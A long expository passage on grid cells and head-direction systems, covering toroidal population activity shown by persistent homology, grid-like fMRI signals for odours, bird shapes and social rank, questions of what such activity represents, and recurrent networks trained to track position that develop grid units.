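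It is less clear that the rat uses the sweeps. Those that Vollan and colleagues found pointed off the sides of tracks where the rat could only go forwards, and they continued in REM sleep. Earlier researchers had seen activity in the hippocampus run alternately down the two arms of a maze as a rat approached a fork, and took it as a sign that the rat was considering its options. *Decoding Medial Entorhinal Cortical Dynamics Produces Planning‐Like Alternations in Hippocampal theta Sequences* offers a simpler explanation. In its simulations, straight entorhinal sweeps ignored the shape of a T-shaped maze, but were decoded using only place cells with firing locations on or near the maze. The sweeps then appeared to run down the left and right arms in turn, because the decoder could assign them only to places on the maze.

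Vollan and colleagues think the sweeps help the rat map its surroundings without walking everywhere. They simulated an agent that always aimed its next sweep where it would overlap least with earlier ones. On a straight path, the agent settled into alternating sweeps about 33 degrees to either side, much like the rats. But this doesn't show that the brain gains anything from covering space efficiently, because neural fatigue could produce the alternating sweeps whether or not they help the rat. *A systems model of alternating theta sweeps via firing rate adaptation* (2025) reproduces the alternation in an attractor network whose neurons respond less after they have been active, so activity that has just moved left tends to move right next.

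## What persistent homology shows and what it leaves open

If every cell in a grid module fired in the same perfect lattice, the module's activity would necessarily lie on a torus. Real lattices are irregular and neurons are noisy, so researchers have to check whether the activity still lies on one. They can't do this by eye, because a recording of 150 cells gives a cloud of points in 150 dimensions. Persistent homology counts the loops and cavities in such a cloud that persist across many scales.

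### Joining the points

Each point in the cloud is the population activity at one moment. Persistent homology joins every pair of points within a chosen distance of each other, then fills in the triangle between any three points that are all joined to one another and the solid enclosed by any four that are. As the distance increases, separate pieces merge, loops appear and later fill in, and hollow cavities open and close. A bar for each feature runs from the distance at which it appears to the distance at which it vanishes. Long bars probably reflect the shape of the cloud, while short ones usually depend on which moments the recording happened to include.

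At six moments, the bump in the six-neuron ring is at 0, 60, 120, 180, 240 and 300 degrees. The firing rates are 60, 30, 0, 0, 0 and 30 when the bump is at 0 degrees, and 30, 60, 30, 0, 0 and 0 when it is at 60 degrees. Four of the rates differ by 30, so the points for these two moments are √(4 × 30²) = 60 apart. The distance is 94.9 for bumps separated by 120 degrees and 103.9 for opposite bumps.

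| Joining distance | Pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 to 94.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 94.9 to 103.9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 103.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the loop is real. The cavity appears because, at a distance of 94.9, the filled triangles happen to fit together like the eight faces of an octahedron, which stays hollow until opposite points join. The loop's bar is about four times as long as the cavity's. If we add the six bumps halfway between the existing six, neighbouring points are only 42.4 apart, so the loop appears at a smaller distance and its bar grows from 35 to 52.

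Researchers compare the number of long bars with the counts for known shapes:

| Shape | Pieces | Loops | Cavities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Torus | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Sphere | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On a torus, one loop goes around the hole and the other around the tube, and the cavity is the hollow inside the tube. A sphere has no such loops because any loop drawn on it can shrink to a point.

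Different shapes can have the same counts. A sphere with two hoops attached has one piece, two loops and one cavity, just like a torus. *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* gives conditions under which the counts are enough to identify a torus. The points must come from a closed surface that is two-dimensional everywhere, has no edges or singular points, and keeps left and right distinct. The sphere with hoops doesn't meet these conditions, but you can't tell that from the counts alone. It therefore helps to check whether each cell fires in a single patch of the supposed torus, as a grid cell should.

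### The torus in waking and sleeping rats

The strongest evidence for the torus comes from Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*. They recorded 7,671 cells in three rats, using silicon probes with many recording sites, and identified six grid modules of 66 to 189 grid cells each. They set aside the grid cells that also responded to head direction. The rats foraged in a box 1.5 metres square, ran on a raised track shaped like a wagon wheel, and slept in a small box.

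The raw data needed a lot of preparation. The team smoothed each cell's spikes over time, sampled the population activity every 50 milliseconds and, for the waking sessions, dropped the moments when the rat was nearly still. They kept the 15,000 moments with the most activity, projected the data onto the six directions in which the activity varied most, and thinned the cloud to 1,200 points. Six is a sensible number because a triangular lattice is roughly the sum of three sets of parallel stripes, and locating the rat within each set takes two numbers, a cosine and a sine.

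To decide which bars counted as long, the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with each cell's spikes shifted in time by a random amount. In the open box, all six modules had one piece, two loops and one cavity that outlasted anything in the shifted data. On the track, the cells' lattices became irregular but the torus remained. Nearly every cell fired in one patch of the torus, and that patch moved by only 31.5 degrees around the torus on average between the box and the track, compared with 135.8 degrees when the team paired the cells' maps at random.

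Five of the six modules also showed a torus in REM sleep, and four did in slow-wave sleep. The cells kept their positions on the torus between waking and sleep about as well as they had between the box and the track. One module, with 72 cells in the sleep analysis, showed no torus in either stage. Another showed one in REM sleep but not in slow-wave sleep, until the team analysed only the 69 cells that tend to fire in bursts.

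### Attractor or input?

In an attractor network, the connections among the cells keep the activity on the torus. In feedforward models, each grid cell learns its lattice from outside signals, such as those from the hippocampus. Both kinds of model produce a torus as long as the rat stays in one box.

If grid cells inherit their pattern from their inputs, their activity should change differently than if an attractor produces it. Place cells in the hippocampus, which could supply such inputs, change which of their neighbours they fire with, both between environments and in sleep. If grid cells merely inherited their pattern from them, two grid cells that fired together in the box need not do so on the track or in sleep. An attractor would keep them firing together in all these conditions, as Gardner and colleagues found. In sleep, the head-direction ring that Chaudhuri and colleagues studied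 stayed intact only during REM.

The comparison across states matters because a torus in a single waking recording is weak evidence for an attractor. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) describes a simulation in which unconnected grid cells fired independently, at rates set by the rat's position and the brain's rhythms. Their activity still had a clear torus. But in sleep such cells would have no position signal to keep them in step, so the simulation doesn't explain the torus that Gardner and colleagues found there.

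Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024), in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, report another state in which the torus persists. They reanalysed recordings from mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed, so the animals could only run forwards and stayed in one place. The activity still covered a torus, and cells fired at the same places on it as when the mouse explored an open box. Running in a straight line can cover the surface because a straight path that isn't lined up with the lattice returns to a slightly different place each time it goes round the torus, and eventually passes close to every point.

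These results still don't identify the connections between neurons. Gardner and colleagues allow that feedforward inputs may work alongside an attractor, and another region could hold the torus and pass it on to the cells they recorded. Kim and colleagues addressed a similar worry in the fly by creating a new bump of activity with a laser, but Gardner and colleagues only recorded. Persistent homology can't fill this gap. Kang, Xu and Morozov (2021) point out in *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* that averaging spikes over a fifth of a second erases the fast signals that would show which neuron drives which.

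### Missed loops and false ones

A single outlying data point can hide a loop. Suppose all six neurons in the example fire at 20 spikes per second at one moment. This adds a point in the middle of the ring, 54.8 from each of the six bumps. When neighbouring bumps join at a distance of 60, each pair forms a triangle with the middle point, so the loop fills in as soon as it forms. With twelve bumps, the loop appears but vanishes at 60 instead of 94.9.

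Uneven sampling can also hide a loop. If the animal never faces 240 or 300 degrees, the other four bumps form an arc. A distance threshold large enough to join the arc's two ends also fills in everything between them, so no loop appears.

Kang and colleagues measured such limits in simulations, where they knew the right answer. About 20 ideal, noise-free grid cells were enough to find the torus reliably, but about 80 were needed with realistic noise in the spikes. Persistent homology failed when the lattice spacing was larger than the enclosure, because the simulated rat then never covered a whole tile. It also failed when the cells' lattices differed too much, and in that case adding cells didn't help.

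Mixing different groups of cells creates a further problem. In the same simulations, grid cells and head-direction cells together gave a shape with three loops, two for position and one for heading. If one group was much larger, only that group's shape appeared. A similar problem occurs in real recordings. When Hermansen and colleagues plotted all 483 grid cells from one of Gardner's rats, they saw no recognisable shape. They then picked out 75 cells whose firing was closely related and found three loops, one of which tracked the rat's heading.

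Preparing the data can create false loops. Smoothing spreads each spike over time, which turns even random activity into a continuous path, and the path closes a loop if it returns near an earlier point. Di Sarra and colleagues warn that smoothing and reducing the number of axes may affect the result unpredictably. Gardner and colleagues' shifted data partly control for this, because they were prepared the same way. But shifting the spikes also destroys every relation between the cells, so a bar that is longer than those from the shifted data shows that something coordinates the cells but doesn't identify it. The light sensors on the swivel chair would also pass this test while the lamp was on, because they all respond to the lamp.

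There is also no agreed way to decide how long a bar must be to count as a real feature. Gardner and colleagues call their criterion a heuristic. Using the same recordings, di Sarra and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test with two scores, one for loops and one for the cavity, which both equal 1 for an ideal torus. In most modules both scores were between 0.6 and 0.9. The module that had shown no torus in sleep had passed the original test in the open box, but its scores there were 0.60 for loops and 0.34 for the cavity. One session from another module scored 0.45 and 0.56. The torus is therefore clear in most of the recorded modules but doubtful in one or two.

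### From a loop to a heading

Persistent homology can find a loop in neural activity without identifying the variable that changes around it. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (Grande and Meilă, 2026) offers a way to identify that variable. The researcher supplies a list of candidate angles, such as the animal's heading. For each candidate, the method calculates how many times the angle winds round as the activity goes once round the loop. Heading should wind once, twice the heading should wind twice, and an unrelated angle should not wind at all. If several candidates account for the loop, the method picks the one that changes most smoothly along it.

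They tried it on head-direction cells from the postsubiculum of a mouse. When the list included the heading from the tracking system, that angle wound round the loop almost exactly once. They then took the tracked heading off the list and chose seven cells whose preferred directions covered the circle, treating their order as unknown. Ignoring starting point and direction, seven cells can be arranged round a circle in 7!/(7 × 2) = 360 different orders, and the method picked the right one.

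The division by 14 reflects a limit of this success, because all 14 combinations of seven starting points and two directions of travel fit the neural data equally well. The recovered angle could therefore run clockwise while the mouse turns anticlockwise, and it matched the tracked heading only "up to orientation".

The method also depends on which candidate variables are on its list. The bearing of a distant lamp goes once round the loop whenever heading does, and almost as smoothly, so it would fit the activity nearly as well as heading if someone included it. The method compares candidates by how they vary with the activity, so it has the same problem that covariation alone doesn't settle which of several contents the activity represents.

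### Testing the argument from shape to content

One might argue that a grid module represents the rat's position within a tile of the lattice because the module's activity and that position have the same shape. The activity lies on a torus, and the network itself keeps it there. The rat's position within one tile also varies over a torus. The conclusion follows if activity represents whatever has the same shape.

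The recordings support the claim that the activity lies on a torus, with some doubt about the weakest module. They also give good reason to think that the network helps keep it there, but only because the torus persists when the inputs change. If it didn't, the shape might simply come from the stimulus. Gardner and colleagues note that in bats, the pitch of the head and its compass direction together form a torus, so the activity of cells that merely responded to both angles would also lie on one. They point out that a floor isn't a torus, so grid cells can't have copied the shape from it.

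A floor is a flat patch with edges. It becomes a torus only when someone divides it into tiles, using the cells' own spacing, and treats matching points in different tiles as the same. The module does correspond to the tile, but nobody could have found the tile by studying the room, so the shared shape isn't independent evidence that the cells are about the room.

The claim that activity represents whatever shares its shape is the weakest. Imagine a robot arm whose shoulder and elbow can both turn through a full circle. Two sensors on the shoulder read the cosine and sine of its angle α, and two on the elbow do the same for its angle β. The four readings,

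(cos α, sin α, cos β, sin β),

lie on a torus, with one piece, two loops and one cavity. If shape determined content, the rat's grid module would represent the position of a robot arm as well as it represents a place on the floor.

Appealing to what the system computes doesn't remove this ambiguity. Xu and colleagues argue only that path integration on a plane is sufficient to produce a torus, so finding a torus doesn't show that the system path integrates. The arm's angles even add up in the way the argument requires, because turning the shoulder and then the elbow leaves both joints at the same angles as turning the elbow first.

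Shape doesn't determine distance either. Stretching the torus doesn't change the counts, so modules with spacings of 40 and 56 cm have the same ones. Xu and colleagues distinguish distances along the surface of the torus, straight-line distances between patterns of firing rates, and distances on the floor as a decoder recovers them. These distances can grow at different rates, even on the six-neuron ring. The straight-line distance between firing rates is 60 units for bumps 60 degrees apart, but only 103.9 units for bumps three times as far apart, at 180 degrees.

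The shape also doesn't determine the mapping, meaning which point on the torus goes with which place. Once we choose an origin, we can number the points on a ring in only two directions, but there are infinitely many ways to assign coordinates on a torus. For example, if we replace the first phase with the sum of the two, a point with phases of 90 and 180 degrees gets the coordinates 270 and 180, and every point still has a unique pair. Grande and Meilă's method selects the two simple angles on a test torus because their sum changes faster across the surface. That choice relies on distances, which the hole counts leave out.

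Kang and colleagues reconstructed a rat's path from the activity of simulated grid cells without using the rat's true position. In the noise-free simulations, almost all the reconstructions were within 4 cm of the true path on average, in an enclosure 180 cm across. But to get this match, the researchers could shift, rotate, reflect and rescale the reconstructed path to fit the true one. The activity therefore gave them the path's shape, but they needed the true path to set its location, direction, handedness and size.

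In a living animal, the mapping can change while the torus stays the same. Hermansen and colleagues found that in mice running along a virtual track, the alignment between the torus and the track sometimes drifted or jumped. A stable alignment quickly disappeared when the experimenters made the scenery fainter, and returned when they restored the contrast.

### Adding the circuit, the dynamics and the behaviour

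Someone who reads content off a manifold can reply that neuroscientists never rely on shape alone. In *A unifying perspective on neural manifolds and circuits for cognition*, Langdon, Genkin and Engel (2023) argue that a manifold by itself only describes activity, and they urge researchers to connect it with the circuit that produces it, how the activity changes over time and the animal's behavior. They warn that different circuits can produce the same manifold. In rodents, for example, researchers have not found strong connections among head-direction cells, so the ring might arise from inhibition between these cells and cells that respond to turning.

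The fly's compass is their best example of all the parts fitting together, and each kind of evidence rules out some candidates for what the activity represents. The closed loop rules out quantities such as walking speed, because a speed that keeps increasing never returns to its starting value. The neurons that shift the bump respond to turns, which rules out the time of day. Flies also react when the bump is displaced, so the activity does more than follow their turns. The remaining candidates are heading and anything that varied with it in every condition tested, such as the bearing of a very distant landmark.

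Even with so much other evidence, the shape is informative because it limits what later neurons could extract from the activity, however well their connections suit the task. That is why a single grid module can't represent one particular place on the floor. Researchers then have to use the other evidence to choose among the contents that the shape allows.

The evidence is less complete for grid cells than for the fly's compass. Langdon and colleagues say that the manifold and circuit accounts of grid cells have begun to converge, but that nobody has yet shown directly that the two correspond. One test would be to shift the activity of all of a mouse's grid modules around their tori while the mouse is finding its way home in the dark, by the amounts that normally accompany a 10 cm step to the east. If the mouse relies on these cells, it should look for its refuge about 10 cm too far west.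 An error of that size and direction would connect points on the torus with distances on the floor, which persistent homology can't do by counting loops.

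## Grid-like signals for sounds, odours and concepts

Grid cells also fire in tasks where the animal doesn't walk anywhere. Researchers have recorded them while rats controlled the pitch of a tone, and have reported similar cells in monkeys looking at pictures. Brain scans of people thinking about bird shapes, smells or social rank show a pattern that many researchers attribute to grid cells. If a point on a module's torus can correspond to a place on the floor in one task and a pitch in another, it doesn't always represent a place.

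Recordings from single neurons are more direct evidence than scans. An electrode shows the pitch at which a particular grid cell fires. A scanner measures the combined metabolic activity of thousands of neurons, so researchers have to infer the presence of grid cells from a regularity in the total.

### A tone in place of a track

In *Mapping of a non-spatial dimension by the hippocampal/entorhinal circuit*, Aronov, Nevers and Tank (2017) trained rats to push down a joystick that switched on a 2 kHz tone. The pitch rose while the rat held the joystick down, and the rat earned water if it let go when the tone was between 15 and 22 kHz. The speed of the rise varied from trial to trial, so the rats couldn't succeed by timing alone. They let go in the target range on about 71 per cent of trials.

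In the medial entorhinal cortex, 51 per cent of 1,164 cells changed their firing rate during the task. Some fired around the same pitch whether the tone reached that pitch early or late, much as a place cell fires at one spot on a track. The team also recorded cells while the rats foraged for food, and identified 105 grid cells. Of these, 34 per cent took part in the tone task, compared with 46.5 per cent of the other entorhinal cells, so grid cells had no special role in it.

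When the team played the same rising tones to rats that weren't doing the task, only 1.7 per cent of 295 hippocampal cells responded, compared with 31.1 per cent during the task. They reported this comparison only for hippocampal cells, so it doesn't show whether grid cells depend on the task in the same way.

*Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?*, a critical review, objects that Aronov and colleagues ignored the rats' location, and points out that only 9.4 per cent of the entorhinal cells followed pitch itself. The first objection is weaker for six of the nine rats, which had to keep their noses in a port during the tone. Aronov's team added the port after noticing that the first three rats sometimes moved their heads.

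A harder question is whether a grid cell's response to pitch is related to its lattice. If the tone moves a module's activity along its torus, cells with neighbouring phases in the box should also fire at neighbouring pitches. In a hypothetical module where one phase advances by half a cycle per octave, cell A, with phase 0, might fire at 3 kHz. Cell B, at 90 degrees, should then fire half an octave higher, at about 4.2 kHz, and cell C, at 180 degrees, should fire at 6 kHz. A should fire again at 12 kHz. If B fired at 9 kHz instead, the cells would have lost the order they had in the box.

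Aronov and colleagues couldn't test whether the responses were a slice through the lattice, because each grid cell typically fired at no more than three points in the task. Of two grid cells from the same module, one was active in the tone task and the other was silent. This could mean that which cells fire in the task doesn't depend on the torus. But a single path across a torus also misses some cells' patches, so the observation is consistent with both explanations.

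Cells from modules with wider lattice spacing had wider firing fields in the tone task, with a median of 1.36 seconds compared with 0.78 seconds for cells from modules with narrower spacing. This hints at a shared mechanism, though a cell that changes its firing rate slowly might have wide fields in any task.

### Where a monkey looks

Killian, Jutras and Buffalo (2012), in *A Map of Visual Space in the Primate Entorhinal Cortex*, reported neurons in monkeys that fired when the animal's gaze landed on any of several regularly spaced points in a picture. *Entorhinal cortex receptive fields are modulated by spatial attention, even without movement* describes a test in which monkeys shifted their attention while keeping their eyes still. According to the published reviews of that study, the proportion of grid cells was 14 per cent, similar to Killian and colleagues' figure but low compared with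 rats.

According to *Neural Correlates of Spatial Navigation in Primate Hippocampus*, grid tuning for visual space is much weaker than the rodent grid code. It is unclear whether the primate code differs or whether the recordings came from a region that doesn't match the one in rats. These results extend the grid code from where an animal is to where it is looking or attending, but that is still spatial, and a picture is itself a flat surface.

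### Six peaks in a brain scan

Most of the human evidence relies on a method from *Evidence for grid cells in a human memory network* (Doeller, Barry and Burgess, 2010). The method uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which can't detect a single cell's firing lattice. Neighbouring grid cells have different phases, so a block of tissue should be about equally active wherever the person is.

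The direction of movement offered a way round this problem. Some grid cells fire more when a rat runs in a particular direction. In 18 such cells from 8 rats, Doeller and colleagues found that this direction tended to lie along an axis of the cell's lattice. A triangular lattice has three axes, and an animal can run either way along each, which gives six favoured directions 60 degrees apart. Because the grids in one animal share an orientation, the small differences should add up across many cells. The predicted scan signal is

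S(θ) = S₀ + A cos(6(θ − φ)),

where θ is the direction of movement, φ is the orientation of the person's grid, S₀ is the average signal and A is the size of the modulation.

Researchers don't know φ in advance, so they estimate it from half of the data by fitting

b₁ cos 6θ + b₂ sin 6θ.

The size A is √(b₁² + b₂²), and 6φ is the angle whose cosine is b₁/A and whose sine is b₂/A. Suppose b₁ is −1 and b₂ is 1.73. Then A is 2, 6φ is 120 degrees, and φ is 20 degrees. In the other half of the data, the signal should peak when the person moves at 20, 80, 140, 200, 260 or 320 degrees, and dip halfway between. Testing on separate data matters because the fit will find some orientation even in pure noise, but noise in the other half would peak in the same directions only by chance.

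Doeller and colleagues scanned 42 men as they moved around a virtual grassy arena, collecting objects and putting them back. The right entorhinal cortex showed the six peaks during fast movement but not medium or slow movement. Tests for four, five, seven or eight peaks found nothing significant. The orientation varied between people, so no feature of the scenery can explain the six peaks. People with a more consistent orientation across the right entorhinal cortex also remembered the objects' places somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.32.

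As Doeller and colleagues acknowledge, the signal reflects direction and speed but not location. Cells with six preferred directions but no lattice would also produce it. *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations* uses simulations to compare three possible causes. Directional tuning aligned with the grid's axes explains the signal best. A bias among grid cells towards particular phases has no clear support. Cells that fire less after recent activity could also produce the signal, but there are too few recordings to judge. The size of the signal also depends considerably on the path a person takes, so a stronger signal in one task than in another doesn't necessarily mean that grid cells were more active.

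Grid cells could also be present without producing a signal. In *Can we study 3D grid codes non-invasively in the human brain?*, Kim and Maguire (2019) found that a direction-based analysis in three dimensions was sensitive to one type of grid arrangement, so a negative result from that analysis doesn't rule out grid cells with another arrangement.

Even where grid cells cause the signal, it leaves out much of what they could represent. The signal has the same value at θ and θ + 180 degrees, so it can't distinguish walking north from walking south. It also carries no information about phase, which locates an animal within a tile of the lattice.

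### Birds, smells and strangers

Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016), in *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Grid-like Code*, applied the method to pictures of a bird whose neck and legs changed length. Each bird is a point on a plane with neck length on one axis and leg length on the other, and changing the bird's shape moves the point in some direction. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *How the brain makes sense with mental maps* (2016), 28 people trained for several hours to learn which shapes went with which symbols.

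The scans showed a six-fold signal in a set of regions much like those active during spatial navigation. The signal was consistent across sessions less than an hour apart and more than a week apart. Constantinescu and colleagues warned that the coarseness of fMRI "urges caution in making conclusions at the level of neuronal codes" (quoted in Nautilus' *New Evidence for the Strange Geometry of Thought*, 2019).

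On a plane of bird shapes, unlike on a floor, there is no obvious way to compare distances along the two axes. When the neck and the legs each grow by a centimetre, the direction is 45 degrees if both count equally, but about 63 degrees if a centimetre of leg counts double. If the brain scaled the axes differently from the researchers, six directions evenly spaced on its scale would be unevenly spaced on theirs, and the six-fold fit would be worse. A six-fold result therefore suggests that the researchers chose roughly the right units.

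In *Grid-like Neural Representations Support Olfactory Navigation of a Two-Dimensional Odor Space*, Bao, Gjorgieva and colleagues (2019) matched the units by having people rate the strength of each smell. They mixed banana and pine odours at six strengths each, making 36 mixtures. On each trial a person smelled one mixture, and two bars on a screen then showed how much each component would change. The person imagined the result, smelled a second mixture and judged whether it matched what they had imagined. The 25 people in the scanner had trained for four days, and nobody told them about the plane of odours until after the experiment.

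The team found a six-fold signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. The labels on the bars switched places at random, and the bars' directions of movement didn't produce a six-fold signal there. Those directions did produce a four-fold signal in the primary visual cortex, which shows why such a control is necessary.

The average signal in the entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are most expected, showed no grid-like effect. Bao and colleagues then compared patterns of activity across its voxels, the small blocks into which a scan divides the brain. *Grid-cell representations in mental simulation* had used a similar comparison for imagined directions. If grid cells are involved, the patterns for two movements should be more alike when their directions differ by a multiple of 60 degrees. Bao and colleagues found this effect using the grid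 orientation taken from the prefrontal signal. People with a stronger effect also did better on the easiest trials.

Bao and colleagues suggest that poor signal quality hid the average effect in the entorhinal cortex. However, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex failed the pattern test, so each region passed only one of the two tests. The team attributes this to differences in how much activity varies between voxels. That may be right, but using two tests also raises the chance of a false positive.

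Park, Miller and Boorman (2021), *Inferences on a multidimensional social hierarchy use a grid-like code*, studied a social plane with competence and popularity as its axes. Participants learned how competent and how popular a set of supposed entrepreneurs were, then used both traits to choose business partners, according to *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment*. They never saw the people arranged on a plane, so they would have to infer the direct route between any two of them. For example, if one person ranked two places above another on both traits, the route would run at 45 degrees. Park and colleagues found a six-fold signal for these inferred routes in the entorhinal and medial prefrontal cortex. Because participants had not watched anything move along the routes, this result is harder to explain by what was on the screen.

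Other researchers have since found similar signals. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space* reports one for a plane whose axes are warmth and competence. The study's reviewers describe the signal as being in the frontal pole and the posterior medial entorhinal cortex, and note that the design is close to Park and colleagues'. *Grid-like entorhinal representation of an abstract value space during prospective decision making* extends the method to values.

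The results for the entorhinal cortex are mixed. *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system* reports six-fold patterns for emotion concepts in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex but, unexpectedly for the researchers, none in the entorhinal cortex. The prefrontal effect was small, with an average correlation between patterns of 0.080 for movements whose directions differed by a multiple of 60 degrees and 0.073 for the others. The researchers point to weak signal in the entorhinal cortex, as Bao and colleagues did. Weak signal could plausibly explain a negative result, but it also calls for caution about positive results from the same region.

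*Causal role of a neural system for separating and selecting multidimensional social cognitive information* reports a search that found no brain regions arranging people by their distances in a three-dimensional social space. The analysis measured distance, not six-fold symmetry, so the result doesn't contradict Park and colleagues, but it suggests that map-like signals may not extend easily beyond two dimensions.

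There are so many positive results that chance is unlikely to explain them all. They are weaker evidence that grid cells produce the signal, particularly when it appears only in prefrontal cortex. Bao and colleagues note that the few rodent studies that looked for grid cells outside the entorhinal cortex had found them only in two neighbouring areas.

### Four readings of the activity

A grid cell that fires when a tone reaches 6 kHz could still represent a place, which the rat uses to think about pitch by analogy, much as height on a graph can stand for a price. *Brain Bases for Navigating Acoustic Features* notes that people implicitly associate higher tones with higher points in space. If the signal represents places in this way, it should be weaker for qualities that people don't picture spatially, and a spatial task done at the same time should interfere with it. Bao and colleagues'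 participants didn't know about the odour plane, but the sliding bars may have encouraged them to imagine one.

Alternatively, the activity could represent an abstract displacement in two dimensions, whatever those dimensions are. Downstream neurons should then process displacements the same way in every task. A circuit that finds the direct route between two places by subtracting their phases should also find the direct route between two social ranks, and damaging it should impair both abilities. This interpretation fits well with *Entorhinal grid-like codes and time-locked network dynamics track others navigating through space*, which reports the six-fold signal in people watching someone else move.

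On a third reading, the content depends on the input that currently drives the cells. The activity represents position when the rat's steps move it around the torus, and pitch when the joystick does. If the joystick controlled the brightness of a lamp instead, the same states would represent brightness. Unlike the abstract reading, this one implies that an error is always about something specific. If the activity ran ahead of the tone, the rat would be wrong about pitch, not just about how far it had moved along some dimension.

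The signal could also be an artefact of eye movements. In *Hexadirectional coding of visual space in human entorhinal cortex*, Nau, Navarro Schröder and colleagues (2018) found a six-fold signal that followed gaze direction during a visual tracking task, and *Entorhinal grid-like codes for visual space during memory formation* links such a signal to the rapid eye movements people make while viewing scenes. Someone watching a bird's neck and legs stretch may move their eyes in step with the changes, and the scanner could then pick up a code for gaze. If so, the signal should disappear when researchers control eye movements, and electrode recordings should show no triangular grid of firing fields in the plane of bird shapes.

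Comparing the cells' phase relations across tasks would help test whether they reuse one torus. The spatial and abstract readings both predict that these relations persist, and so does the third reading if the different inputs drive the same attractor. If the relations did persist, researchers would still have to find out what later neurons do with the activity to choose among the three readings. If the relations broke down, the cells would be taking part in each task separately, and the lattice they show in a box would be no evidence of what they represent in the tone task.

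The closest human evidence is about grid orientation. *Mental search of concepts is supported by egocentric vector representations and restructured grid maps* compares movements through two sets of imaginary molecules, and reports that entorhinal patterns from one set resembled those from the other when the directions differed by a multiple of 60 degrees. But all the cells in a module share an orientation, so the orientation could be the same in two tasks even if the cells' phases were scrambled between them.

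### Two proposals about cognitive maps

The psychologist Edward Tolman proposed in the 1940s that animals navigate with a cognitive map, an internal model of how places are related. In *Navigating cognition*, Bellmund, Gärdenfors and colleagues (2018) extend the idea to thought in general, proposing that place cells and grid cells provide a format for any space whose dimensions are qualities of things. In Nautilus, co-author Christian Doeller gives the example of mapping friends by height, humour or income. Two friends might be close together on one map and far apart on another.

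A format whose dimensions change with the task fits the third reading best. The Max Planck Society's *Navigating our thoughts* announced the proposal in words closer to the spatial reading: "Humans think using their brain's navigation system". Finding the signal in people for qualities they never picture in space would undermine the announcement's version, but not the claim about a shared format.

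Bellmund and colleagues also rely on remapping, in which a different combination of place cells fires together when an animal enters a different room. According to Nautilus, unrelated patterns for two rooms keep the two from interfering with each other, and the brain could separate its concepts of birds and cars in the same way. Grid cells in a module keep firing together across rooms, so they could provide a structure shared by many maps, while place cells identify the particular map.

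In 2020, Whittington and colleagues built a computer model of this division of labour, based on an idea that some of them had discussed in *What Is a Cognitive Map?* (Behrens, Muller and colleagues, 2018). In the model, entorhinal cells learn how the positions in a structure are related, and hippocampal cells combine each position with whatever is there. For example, someone who knows that a parent's sister is an aunt can work out who the aunt is in a new family after meeting only some of its members. The entorhinal state for "aunt" would be the same in every family, while the hippocampal state would stand for this particular aunt.

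On this account, the entorhinal cortex represents abstract structure and the hippocampus represents concrete content. It predicts that grid cells keep their phase relations between tasks with the same structure, such as two tasks set on flat planes. It doesn't predict a triangular lattice for every kind of knowledge, because some knowledge, such as a family tree, isn't structured like a plane.

### One state, several contents

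A grid module could have different contents in different tasks, provided that later neurons also receive something that indicates the current task. A multimeter works in a similar way. When its needle points to 5, the reading is 5 volts at one switch setting and 5 amps at another, and the user checks the switch to know which.

In Aronov and colleagues' rats, other cells could do that job. Some hippocampal cells were active in only one of the two tasks, so a neuron that received input from both these cells and the grid cells could distinguish a pitch from a place. One could then describe the grid module as a single vehicle with two contents, or describe the vehicle as the combined activity of the module and the other cells, which differs between the tasks. Both descriptions fit what the later neurons can do.

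On Shea's theory, the match between a module's activity and pitch gives the activity content only if the match helps explain why the rats succeed. Aronov and colleagues acknowledge that their rats didn't need to represent the whole range of pitches. They could have waited for one particular sound and then let go, and rats can learn tasks of that kind without the hippocampus. If these rats were just waiting for one sound, a grid cell's activity at 6 kHz might have no content about pitch, even if its phase relations were perfectly preserved.

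The odour and social tasks are better candidates because people had to work out a combination of changes or ranks, and a map of the plane would help them do it. The evidence that they used one is that, among Bao and colleagues' 25 participants, those with a stronger entorhinal pattern tended to do better on the easy trials. But closer attention could have produced both a clearer pattern and more correct answers. Disturbing the entorhinal activity during the task would be a better test, particularly if the mixtures people then expected were wrong in a predictable direction.

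## Grid cells in trained networks and what they imply about the brain

The same grid cells can fire at places in a box and at points in a rising tone, so it is unclear what the cells are for. Some researchers have approached this question by training artificial neural networks for a known purpose, keeping track of position, and then examining the networks' units, which are the counterparts of neurons. Several groups have found units that are active at the corners of a lattice, and have taken this as a clue to why brains have grid cells.

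### From the network to the brain

The simplest form of the argument is that networks trained to track position develop grid cells, and brains have grid cells, so the brain's grid cells exist to track position.

The conclusion also depends on four assumptions. The first is that the task produces the grids, rather than some other choice the researchers made. The second is that networks trained on other tasks rarely develop grids. The third is that the network uses its grid units to track position, because a by-product of training wouldn't reveal what grid cells are for. The fourth is that evolution and learning shaped the brain under constraints similar to the network's.

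A ratio captures the first two premises:

P(grids | trained to track position) / P(grids | trained on something else)

If grids appeared in 80 per cent of networks trained to track position and in 8 per cent of other networks, finding grids in a brain would support position tracking with a likelihood ratio of ten to one, provided that brains develop grids the way networks do. If both figures were 2 per cent, finding grids would not be evidence either way.

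### Two networks from 2018

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, used a network of 100 units. At each of 500 time steps, the network received a simulated animal's speed and direction, and its two outputs had to give the animal's coordinates. Training adjusted the connections to reduce the squared error in the coordinates plus penalties for large connection strengths and high activity. The activity penalty represented the energy that real neurons use.

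After training, the network tracked the animal's position well. Some units were active when the animal was at points on a lattice, and others when it was along a wall or in parallel bands. The wall units appeared early in training and the lattice units later. This roughly matches the order in young rats, whose border cells are present at about two weeks and whose grid cells mature at about four.

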